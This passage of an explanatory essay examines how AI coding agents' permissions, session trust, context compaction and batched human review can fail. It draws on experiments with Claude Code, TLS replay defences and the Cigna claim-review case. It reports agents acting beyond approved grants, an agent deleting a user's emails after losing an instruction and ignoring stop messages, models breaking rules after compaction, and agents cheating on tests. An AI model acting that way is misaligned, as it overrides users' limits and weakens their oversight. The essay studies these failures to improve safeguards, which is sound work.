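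The 45% understates the weakness, because the hook added the notes every time the approved commit ran. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one that named only the source file, and the harness blocked it because the text didn't match the rule. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. The rule therefore blocked a more careful command than the one it allowed. Stray notes do little harm, but a file of passwords could enter the project's history in the same way.

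Wang staged several other situations, all without an attacker.

| What happened later | How it departed from the grant | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| An approved test command read a file that the rule didn't name | Effects went further | 20 of 20 |
| An approved commit included an extra file | Effects went further, with one exception | 9 of 20 |
| A familiar command name led to a different program | Effects went further | 20 of 20 |
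| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | Outside the grant | 18 of 19 |
| A new session used a rule from an earlier one | Outside the grant | 20 of 20 |
| The agent tried to reach the network through the shell when only a web tool had permission | Outside the grant, and the harness refused | 0 of 19 |

The exception was a commit that the agent had combined with a harmless status check. Wang counts the combined command as outside the permission granted and infers that Claude Code's matching is lax. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code checks each part of a chained command separately and lets read-only git commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation.

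The perfect scores in the table depend partly on how Wang defined failure. Wang, not the users, decided what each grant should cover, and chose a strict interpretation. When Claude Code saves a rule for future sessions and a later session uses it, Wang counts that as a failure, although Anthropic says the rule is meant to be used that way. Many developers would also expect a test command to read files. Wang built each environment so that the failure could occur, so the rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary projects. The tests cover one product and one model, and the runs weren't fully independent, since each began with a summary of an earlier session. The commit case is the most convincing, because few people who approve a commit would expect it to include files they had left out.

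Wang then tried a stricter kind of approval, a token bound to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Replaying the recorded runs with this token would have blocked all 18 uses by a helper agent and all 20 uses in a new session. It would have blocked none of the test commands and only one of the nine commits, the one with the status check attached. Comparing a call's details with its grant can show that the call is outside the grant, but it can't detect a call that goes too far only in its effects, because by definition that call's details all match. In six live runs, the token stopped the unapproved use each time, but none of those sessions finished its task.

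Catching excess effects requires monitoring the effects directly. The team that studied the 290 reports built a filesystem, YoloFS, whose rules apply to files instead of commands. In one example, an agent builds a project that relies on malicious outside code, and that code tries to read the user's private login key. A conventional prompt would show only a routine build command. YoloFS lets the build start and prompts the user when a program tries to open the key. If the user's refusal is stored, it applies to every program that tries to open the key later. YoloFS protects only files, so it can't check what an agent sends in an email.

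### Facts that change after the yes

A call can also match its grant but rely on outdated information. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. For example, an agent may find a free hour in a calendar, but a colleague takes it before the agent books it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how often agents' tasks have this structure. From an existing set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, they selected the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and weren't themselves attacks. In 56 of these, an earlier step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. No attacker took part, so the study counted opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks.

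Some of the defences helped more than others. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected at most a quarter of the vulnerable cases. Combining the check and the use into one tool was much better at narrowing the gap between them. With all three defences together, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three tasks in 66.

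The gaps in that benchmark last a second or two, but a standing permission opens a gap of weeks or months, which fusing steps does nothing to close. Suppose a developer allows an agent to push code to a private shared repository, and the company later makes the repository public. The command still matches the rule, but it now publishes whatever the agent pushes. An expiry date would shorten the gap but wouldn't check whether anything had changed.

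Claude Code does make one small check when a tool opens an approved file. The harness confirms that the path still leads to the location it approved. This guards against someone swapping the location, but it doesn't detect changes to the file's contents. Wang considers a broader check, in which the harness would compare the whole environment with its state at the time of approval and ask again if anything had changed. That could catch the repository that became public, but it wouldn't have caught the commit hook, which was already there when the permission began.

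### Android's "ask on first use"

Android 6.0 introduced the same kind of cache to phones a decade ago, under a policy that *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) calls "ask on first use". The phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a sensitive permission, then applies that answer whenever the same app requests the same permission. This improved on the older system, which allowed all such requests once the user installed the app. In November 2016, only 24.3% of Android users had a version with this policy.

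Android's key consists of the app and the permission, but not the circumstances. Someone may let a map app read their location while they plan a route, but object if it does so in the background at night. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a field study of permission requests in everyday phone use, applies contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of the setting. It argues that designers can help people make better security decisions by taking that setting into account. The 2017 study reports its results separately for "defaulters", who tend to give the same answer every time, and "contextuals", whose answers vary with the situation. A stored answer suits defaulters, but it may be wrong for contextuals the next time the app requests the permission.

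Context probably matters more for agents than for apps, because an app mostly does one job, while a coding agent may run the same command on a toy project one day and on a customer database another. In the approval experiments, volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when Hossain and colleagues showed them the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. A rule that matches only command text uses neither. A standing permission to "contact others" would also have allowed both the airport call that most of Yan's participants allowed and the public post that most of them refused.

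The 2017 study counts a privacy violation whenever the policy allows a request that the user would have refused. The same count would work for an agent's standing permissions. Suppose a rule matches 100 calls a month, and each call has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. The chance that the rule allows at least one harmful call is 18% in the first month (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and 70% over six months.

How much protection the rule removes depends on who would otherwise have answered the prompts. Over those six months, it lets through 1.2 harmful calls on average. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of harmful calls, as the paid testers did, would have stopped 0.16 of them, and one who caught 80% would have stopped 0.96. The rule therefore removes little protection for a developer who would have clicked yes anyway, and about six times as much for one who reads the prompts or has a good model reviewer.

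## What can go wrong when trust is carried through a session?

A permission that expires with the session doesn't stay in force for months, as a saved rule can. But a session can last all day, resume next week and include helper agents the user never sees, so an approval given at the start may cover a lot of later work. Internet engineers faced a simpler version of this problem when they tried to speed up secure connections, and they wrote unusually clear rules for it.

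### A faster way to reconnect

TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects traffic between, for example, a phone and a bank. In a normal TLS 1.3 connection, the phone sends an opening message with a fresh random number and its half of a key exchange. The bank's server replies with its own random number, its half of the exchange, and a certificate and signature that prove its identity. Both sides then compute the same secret keys, so the phone has to wait one round trip before it can send its first encrypted request.

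After the phone connects, the server can give it a ticket that stands for a key from that session. On the next visit, the phone presents the ticket, and the two sides skip the certificate. TLS 1.3 also has a faster mode called 0-RTT (zero round-trip time), in which the returning phone encrypts a request with a key from the earlier session and sends it with the opening message. The server can act on this "early data" immediately.

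Early data can be replayed because its key depends only on the old session and the phone's opening message. In a normal connection, the server's fresh random number also helps determine the keys, so resending a recording of earlier traffic doesn't work. With early data, an eavesdropper who copies the phone's traffic can't read or change the request, but can send the same bytes again, and a server without further defences will decrypt and accept them.

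If the request was a price lookup, the server looks up the price twice, which does little harm. If it was a transfer of 100 euros, the server may send another 100 euros. The eavesdropper can't complete the connection without the key, but the server may already have sent the money.

### Three defences and their costs

The IETF, which sets internet standards, listed three defences in RFC 8446, the original TLS 1.3 specification. Rescorla's *RFC 9846* replaced it in July 2026 as a minor update, with the same version number and the same three defences.

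The simplest defence against copied messages is the single-use ticket. The server keeps a database of unused tickets and deletes each one when a client presents it. A copied message's ticket is therefore no longer in the database, and the server falls back to a full connection. This only works if every server the client might reach consults the same database, which is awkward for a company with data centres on several continents.

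A server can instead record a unique value from each recent opening message and refuse early data from any repeat. This takes less storage, but the records still have to agree between locations. If each location keeps only its own records, an attacker can get the same early data accepted once at each. The safest arrangement assigns each ticket to one location, and all others refuse early data that comes with it. A server that has just restarted has no records from before the restart, so it should refuse early data until any message from that period would be too old to accept.

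The remaining defence is a freshness window. The client reports the age of its ticket, and the server uses this to work out when the message should have arrived. If the actual arrival time is too far from that, the server refuses the early data. This check needs no shared state because the server can store the ticket's creation time in the ticket itself. However, on the open internet the window has to be around ten seconds to allow for network delays and inaccurate clocks, and Rescorla warns that a replay window could admit billions of replays. The window is mainly useful for limiting how far back the record of opening messages has to go.

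The specification requires at least that each server accept a given opening message for 0-RTT only once. If a bank had 20 servers that met this minimum but shared no record of the messages they had accepted, a 100-euro transfer copied to all of them could move 2,000 euros.

None of these defences fully handles a client that retries after a failure. An attacker can send a copy of the phone's request to one data centre, which makes the transfer, and make the original fail at another. The phone then repeats the request over a full connection, and the bank treats it as new. Only the bank's own software can catch this, for example by giving each payment a number and refusing to process the same number twice.

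### Which requests may travel early

TLS doesn't distinguish between a price lookup and a transfer, so the software that uses it has to set the rule for which requests may be sent early. For the web, *RFC 8470* (Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau, 2018) allows a client to send a request early if its method is "safe", which roughly means that it only asks for information. Without other information, the client must not send a request early if the method can change something or if the client can't establish that the method is safe.

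The method is an imperfect guide, because some websites make changes in response to requests that should only read data. The server therefore makes the final decision. It can hold the request until the connection is complete, or it can reply "425 Too Early". The client then sends the request again over the completed connection, usually without the user noticing. The server can still answer other requests early.

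Thomson and colleagues add two conditions. Gateways, which pass requests on to other servers, usually can't determine whether a request is safe to replay, so they need a way to tell the destination server that a request arrived early. And if a request isn't safe to process early, every server that might receive it has to wait or refuse it, because an attack can succeed if even one server processes it early.

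### Old messages and new requests

Much of this applies to agents. An approval from earlier in the session can reasonably cover rerunning tests or editing text under version control, because those actions are safe to repeat or easy to undo. Making a payment, sending an email or deleting a database needs a new decision. Like a server that replies "425 Too Early", the harness can pause one action without ending the session. Claude Code's auto mode allows something similar, since a user can add a rule that requires a prompt for certain commands, such as pushing code to a shared repository, while the model reviewer handles the rest.

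The comparison fails because a replay repeats a message the client sent, whereas an agent writes new requests using trust granted earlier. Suppose a user approves a payment of 100 euros to a supplier and lets the agent make payments for the rest of the session. An hour later, the agent pays 5,000 euros to a different account. A record of earlier messages wouldn't catch this, because the payment isn't a copy of any of them. The attacker in the bank example could repeat the 100-euro payment but couldn't change the amount or the recipient.

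"Safe to repeat" is too weak a condition for letting an agent keep a permission throughout a session. Reading the same file twice does no more harm than reading it once, but permission to read files also covers the next file, which may contain everyone's salaries. The condition should be that every action the permission covers is harmless or reversible, including those the agent hasn't tried yet.

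Agents also repeat requests. If a payment service is slow to answer, an agent may assume the payment failed and make it again, just as the phone did. In that case the TLS advice applies directly, and the payment service needs to recognise duplicates.

### What sessions carry in current products

In Claude Code, users can grant session-wide permission when they approve the agent's plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, one approval option accepts the plan and passes later actions to the model reviewer. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, that option instead accepts the plan and turns off nearly all further prompts. But a user who approves a plan has judged only the intended work, not the commands the agent will choose to carry it out.

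Another option lets the agent edit the project's .claude folder for the rest of the session. This folder contains some of Claude Code's configuration, so the approval covers files that affect the agent's later behavior.

Some trust carries over from one session to the next. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session with bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions that run without permission checks. Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. Users therefore usually see the warning only once, before they have any experience of the mode.

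Resuming a session restores its conversation, which may contain standing approvals. A developer in auto mode might write on Monday that the agent may overwrite a certain branch whenever necessary. If the developer resumes the session on Friday, the reviewer can still find that permission in the history, even though a colleague may be using the branch by then.

#### Trusted folders

Coding agents also ask users to trust a whole folder. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes two flaws in how Claude Code did this. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The other flaw let a malicious project steal data, including the access keys to Anthropic's models, before the user had confirmed trust. Anthropic has fixed both.

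Even when a trust dialog works correctly, the user approves only what the folder contains that day. The next time they download a colleague's changes, the folder may contain scripts that nobody on the team has read.

A trusted area can also be larger than the task requires. The configuration that OpenAI published for its own staff lets Codex write anywhere in each user's development folder, so an agent working on one project can change other projects there. This is convenient for work that spans several projects, but it reduces the sandbox's protection.

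Claude Code limits how trust spreads in two ways. Its reviewer trusts the remote repositories the project was using when the session started, but not any that the agent adds later. A project's settings file also can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't grant itself those permissions.

#### Helpers that inherit permission

A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. In Anthropic's developer kit, if the main agent is in bypass mode, auto mode or the mode that accepts file edits, all its sub-agents inherit that mode, and the developer can't set a stricter one for any of them. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may have different instructions and be less constrained than the main agent. In bypass mode, they get full access to the system without approval prompts.

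Claude Code's built-in helpers also inherit permissions, but they have fewer tools. According to Anthropic, the helper called Explore can search and read code but can't edit files. To keep research fast and cheap, Explore also skips CLAUDE.md, the file where users write standing instructions for a project. A helper can therefore inherit the user's permissions without the user's instructions. This is reasonable for a helper that only reads, but it would be dangerous for one that could send messages or delete data.

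In auto mode, the reviewer checks the task before a sub-agent starts, each of the sub-agent's actions that would normally need review, and the finished work before the main agent reads the sub-agent's report. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. These checks make inheritance considerably safer than in bypass mode, though the last one can't prevent an action the sub-agent has already taken.

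### How a shortened history can lose an instruction

A session can also lose the limits that came with a permission. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, known as its context window, and long histories are expensive to process. When a session approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards most of the history and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Everything the agent has written to files survives, but an instruction such as "ask me first" may exist only in the conversation, and it is lost if the summary leaves it out.

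In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such a case. She had asked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting her emails. Several messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to her computer.

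Yue is a credible witness to what happened, but the cause is less certain. She said in a follow-up, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed something and hadn't worked this part out. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. The agent may not have read them until it had finished what it was doing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* relies on Yue's own report, so it doesn't establish the cause.

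#### Testing the explanation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a simulated inbox and a small open model from OpenAI. Before compaction, the agent made no unapproved deletions in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

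Part of that increase may have come from the message to continue rather than from compaction. But the summaries are evidence that losing the instruction also contributed. It survived in only 25 of the 100, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 in which it was missing (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, a large improvement but not a complete fix. A single reminder may not fully undo errors in the summary, which in one session had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails.

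Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks in which the user asks for something that an earlier rule forbids, such as emailing someone outside the company. With the full history available, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of runs, though two of the seven almost never did. With no rule in place, they took the same actions in 47% of runs, so compaction removed well over half of the rules' effect. The tests used very short summaries, which makes losing a rule more likely than in an ordinary session.

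Chen also traced the violations to the missing rule in one model, GLM-5.1. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and the same summary with the rule restored led to none. The model also obeyed the rule in a long history without compaction, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the violations.

Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. A test that uses only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem. A user's instruction to "ask me first" before deleting old newsletters is much more like a spending limit, because nothing in a model's training makes that deletion look wrong.

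#### How much real sessions lose

These experiments put a rule in place to see whether it would disappear. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, instead examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. They found 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction and had a model judge whether each one was still in the next summary.

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
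|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All instructions | 19% |

The overall loss is far smaller than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where summaries lost 83% of the instructions on average. The difference is understandable, because those tests mostly used small open models and inserted an instruction into a long, mostly unrelated history, while people in real sessions usually give instructions about the work at hand. Still, the summaries here lost more than a third of the instructions about what to leave alone, which matter most for oversight. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small and using a second model as the judge gave an overall loss of 24.5%.

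Losses also build up, because each new summary is based on the last one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary had lost about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the harness explicitly prompted for a summary that kept the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

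A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In the same programming test, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. Scores on ordinary tasks don't necessarily reveal the problem either. Two of the models did about as well however often the harness compacted their history, because they could find their progress in their files. A company that measures only whether its agent finishes the job could conclude that compaction is harmless.

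#### Keeping the limit outside the summary

A model reviewer may not catch the agent's mistake, because the reviewer can lose the same instruction. Claude Code's reviewer treats a statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action, even when its normal rules would allow it. But Anthropic says the reviewer looks for such statements in the conversation each time, so it can lose them when the conversation is compacted. Anthropic recommends forbidding the action with a rule in the settings, which aren't part of the conversation history. Such a rule only matches the text of a command, however, so it still has gaps.

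Harnesses can also protect instructions automatically. In Chen's experiments, rules in the system message, which the harness did not summarise, lost none of their effect. Copying a rule back into the conversation after each compaction also reduced violations to zero, and took only about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to find the user's instructions and attach them to the summary, and more than 90% survived. A few sentences take up very little of a 100,000-token history, so developers have little excuse for not building harnesses that keep them. Recognising which sentences matter is harder, because users don't label their limits.

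### Trust that runs out

An agent's session is more like sudo than TLS. Sudo is a program that lets people on Unix-like computers run commands with an administrator's powers. After entering their password, a user can run any further commands their account permits without entering it again for a limited time, normally five minutes in the standard version. Like session trust, this covers new requests as well as repeats.

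Sudo's time limit suits a person who types a few commands and then walks away, but it would restrain an agent much less. An agent that runs a command every five seconds can run 60 in five minutes, and each use of sudo restarts the clock, so the permission may never expire while the agent keeps working. A limit on the number of actions or the amount of money would suit agents better than a time limit.

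Web browsers had a different problem with trust that had been withdrawn. A certificate confirms a website's identity until it expires, but the issuer can revoke it early, for instance after someone steals the site's private key. To check for this, a browser had to contact the issuer, which delayed the page. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway. An attacker who could impersonate the site could often block the request too, so the check tended to fail just when it was needed. In 2012, Chrome dropped most of these online checks and relied instead on a list of selected revocations that Google sent to the browser.

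The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire sooner. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, offers certificates that last about six days. When a certificate expires, trust in it ends without anyone having to respond, whereas under the old system trust continued if nobody responded.

Agent permissions would benefit from the same default, but they are harder to renew because a person has to approve each renewal, whereas software can replace a certificate overnight. Ten permissions that expired every hour would produce up to 80 extra prompts in an eight-hour day, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. It may be better for a permission to expire when the work that needs it is done. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent temporary permission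 for one subtask and withdraws it as soon as the subtask is finished. The agent no longer needs the permission by then, so in most cases nobody has to be asked again.

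## What is lost when many actions are reviewed together?

A harness can also cut interruptions through batched review, in which a person judges many actions in one decision or one sitting. The person may review a plan before the agent starts, a queue of waiting actions, or finished work such as a large code change. Reviewing a plan or a queue lets the person stop an action before it runs, but a review of finished work comes after the agent has acted.

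People can review an agent's actions together as a plan, as a batch of waiting actions, or as finished work, and all three methods are in use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how users of the coding agent Devin can approve a plan and comment on it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, puts waiting actions into a single request by default, according to its documentation. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step.

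Developers also batch actions to make the agent itself faster. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports a test in which an agent filled in a 28-field form. Entering one field at a time took 38 tool calls and 245 seconds, while entering several at once took 10 calls and 105 seconds. Batching suits a form because nobody needs to check one field before the agent fills in the next. But if a harness requires approval for each tool call, the reviewer would then have to judge several entries at a time.

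### Seconds per action

Suppose a reviewer has one hour for the 500 outside calls in the invented month, or 7.2 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using a conventional prompt typically took more than twice that long and still approved over half of the unsafe requests. At the pace of people with the best display (33.2 seconds per decision), the reviewer would get through 108 calls. If the ten harmful calls are spread evenly, about two of them are among those 108, and a reviewer who stops 75.8% of the harmful calls they read would catch 1.6 on average. The experiment didn't test anyone at 7.2 seconds per call, so skimming all 500 might catch more or fewer.

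When 500 actions are queued as one large task, the easiest way to finish sooner is to read less. Batching doesn't require less time per action, since the same reviewer could spend four hours on the queue and still avoid about twenty interruptions a day.

In March 2023, ProPublica described a process called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. Software compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records. The signature was supposed to be a real check, because many states require a doctor to review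 a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) said that the review takes place after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that it applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers, and that doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna did not give a different figure for the time per case in either statement.

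This defence is partly reasonable, because a doctor who reads the file will usually agree with the software if the list of diagnoses is right. But reviewing denials in batches misses the cases where the doctor would have disagreed. One patient had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because nobody had documented the deficiency before the test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so appeals would leave most such mistakes uncorrected. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

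The courts haven't settled the matter either. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of a proposed class action continue but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

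### The price of refusing a batch

A reviewer who does notice a bad action may still approve it if the only alternative is to refuse the whole batch. Suppose one action in a batch of n looks suspicious and the others are harmless. Let p be the probability that the suspicious action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and c the cost of losing or redoing one good action. Refusing the batch avoids an expected loss of pH. It costs (n − 1)c for the other actions, plus (1 − p)c for the chance that the suspicious action was harmless as well. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only when

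pH > (n − 1)c + (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to

p > nc / (H + c).

The suspicion needed to refuse rises in proportion to the size of the batch. Suppose each good action takes a minute to redo.

| Actions in the batch | Suspicion needed if the harm costs 500 minutes (about a day's work) | Suspicion needed if it costs 50,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 1% |

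With 500 actions and a day's work at stake, even an alert, careful reviewer who is 90% sure that something is wrong does better, on average, to approve the batch. Batching raises the threshold for objecting, as rare targets do, but here the higher threshold is a sensible response to how much work a refusal would lose. The threshold stays low only when the possible harm is very large.

The obvious remedy is to let people refuse single actions within a batch. LangChain's documentation asks for a separate decision on each action, but in *HITL* (short for human in the loop), a post on LangChain's forum, elozano98 asked why refusing one action refused all of them. Another user confirmed that the JavaScript version did this, unlike the Python version, and proposed a fix. Batched review can also fail when actions bypass the usual route. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations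 Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, found that LangChain's batched review failed in four of six such test runs, while reviewing each action as it ran worked in all six.

Refusing actions individually helps less when they depend on each other. If an agent has booked a hotel for the wrong week, and then a taxi and a restaurant for the same week, refusing the hotel makes the other bookings useless.

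It can also be unclear what a refusal rules out. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. The paper recommends that tools let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Refusing 50 actions with one click gives the agent even less information about what was wrong.

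### Checkpoints during the work

Smaller batches make it easier to refuse, but they interrupt the user more often. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check everything either. One would rather have done the whole task themselves than check the agent at each step.

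The researchers built a model of this pattern. Each checkpoint takes time, but skipping one leaves a longer stretch of work that may contain an undetected error. If each step has a 93% chance of being right, a stretch of four steps contains at least one error 25% of the time (1 − 0.93⁴), and a stretch of sixteen contains at least one 69% of the time. A longer stretch also leaves more work to search and redo. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

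Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the checkpoints, which also cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). Nearly all the gain came from tasks with early errors, where the checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. They made little difference to the time when the error came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had to think about only the most recent steps.

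The study measured time rather than safety, and its simulated agent often made errors. With 93% accuracy per step, the agent would finish a sixteen-step task without a mistake only 31% of the time. Today's agents are more reliable, so a model that counts only time would give them fewer checkpoints. Fewer checkpoints make sense when an agent is filling a shopping basket, but a check before it deletes a database can be worthwhile even if the agent is almost always right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model could account for more than time and require a checkpoint before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

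### Harm that appears only in the sequence

The best argument for reviewing actions together is that a series of permitted steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the agent was allowed to read invoices, write files and email the auditor, so someone judging each step separately would have no reason to object when it sent raw rows it had been forbidden to send.

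The best display in the experiment was designed for this problem. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. One statement above the buttons gives the combined effect of the actions, which here is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that statement. The display leaves the reviewer to decide whether the effect breaks the restriction.

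A separate program collects the facts for this screen, without relying on the agent's own account of its work. When the agent writes a file, the program records everything that went into it:

history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input k).

The new file inherits the history of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps a sensitive source from dropping out of the record.

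The researchers also tested the program without human reviewers. It flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions (89%) and 5 of 120 harmless ones. It caught 69 of the 80 forbidden actions that could be recognised only from earlier steps, but just 16 of them when the researchers removed its record of accumulated changes. A reviewer who sees only the latest action is probably limited in much the same way.

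People still missed many harmful actions when they had the whole history. They approved 29 of 80 with a plain chronological log and 22 of 80 with the new screen. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display. These groups are too small for a firm comparison, but a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

The volunteers in this experiment saw the history of the work but decided on only one pending action at a time. The results therefore support showing reviewers the whole sequence, which can be done without asking them to approve it all at once. In the invoice example, the harness could let the agent read and write files freely and require approval only when the agent tries to email the report. The reviewer would see how the agent made the file and could refuse the email without losing the rest of the work.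 At around half a minute per decision, this is practical for a few important actions a day but not for hundreds.

### Plans that look right

A plan also shows the reviewer a whole sequence of actions before the agent has done any work that a refusal would waste. This may be one reason Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions.

But a convincing plan can still be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, though it didn't make their trust better match whether the outcome was correct. The researchers suggest that plausible plans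 misled them. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks people's changes made the plan worse. Newer models presumably write better plans, but that could make the remaining errors harder to notice.

The agent may also depart from a correct plan. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it did. In one case the list recorded a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July. Someone who had approved the correct step, "select 4 July", in advance would still have got the wrong booking.

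### Finished code

Programmers have long reviewed finished work in batches. A pull request, for example, is a proposed set of changes to a shared project, which maintainers either merge (accept) or reject. A single pull request may contain hundreds of edits.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. Of the merged requests that people had written with an AI agent, 79.0% had no recorded comment or review from anyone except the author and automated tools, compared with 19.8% of those that people had written alone. The requests written with AI were also merged faster. For contributors with no earlier code in the project, the average time to merge was 0.18 days (about four hours) with AI, compared with 3.68 days for similar contributors without it. Newcomers who worked with an agent got the least feedback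 of any group, although newcomers normally get the most.

Gao and colleagues suspect that people used agents mainly for easier tasks, which would need less review. Maintainers may also have read changes without commenting on them. By contrast, only 1.3% of pull requests from agents alone closed without a human comment or review, and maintainers merged just 55.3%. Perhaps maintainers check work less carefully when a person's name is on it because they assume that person has already checked it. If that person was relying on the maintainers to check it, nobody would have read the code properly.

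Other studies complicate the result. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human-written ones in the same projects, but other agents did much of the reviewing. People took part in 42% of the reviews of agent-written requests and 47% of the reviews of human-written ones. About a quarter of their comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

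The findings are compatible if many AI-written changes get no human comment and the rest need more discussion than usual. But none of these comparisons isolates the size of the change, so they can't separate the effect of batching from the effect of AI authorship. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how well review protects against mistakes, because a long discussion may come from a careful reviewer or from bad code.

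## What slips through when a check runs beside or after the action?

Many of an agent's actions take effect immediately, so a check that finishes even one second late may be too late to prevent harm. A late review of code can still prevent harm if the code does nothing until someone merges it. Developers accept the risk of late checks mainly to save the user time.

Suppose a check takes C seconds and the agent's work takes A seconds. The user waits C + A seconds if the agent starts after the check finishes, but only max(C, A) seconds, the longer of the two times, if both start together.

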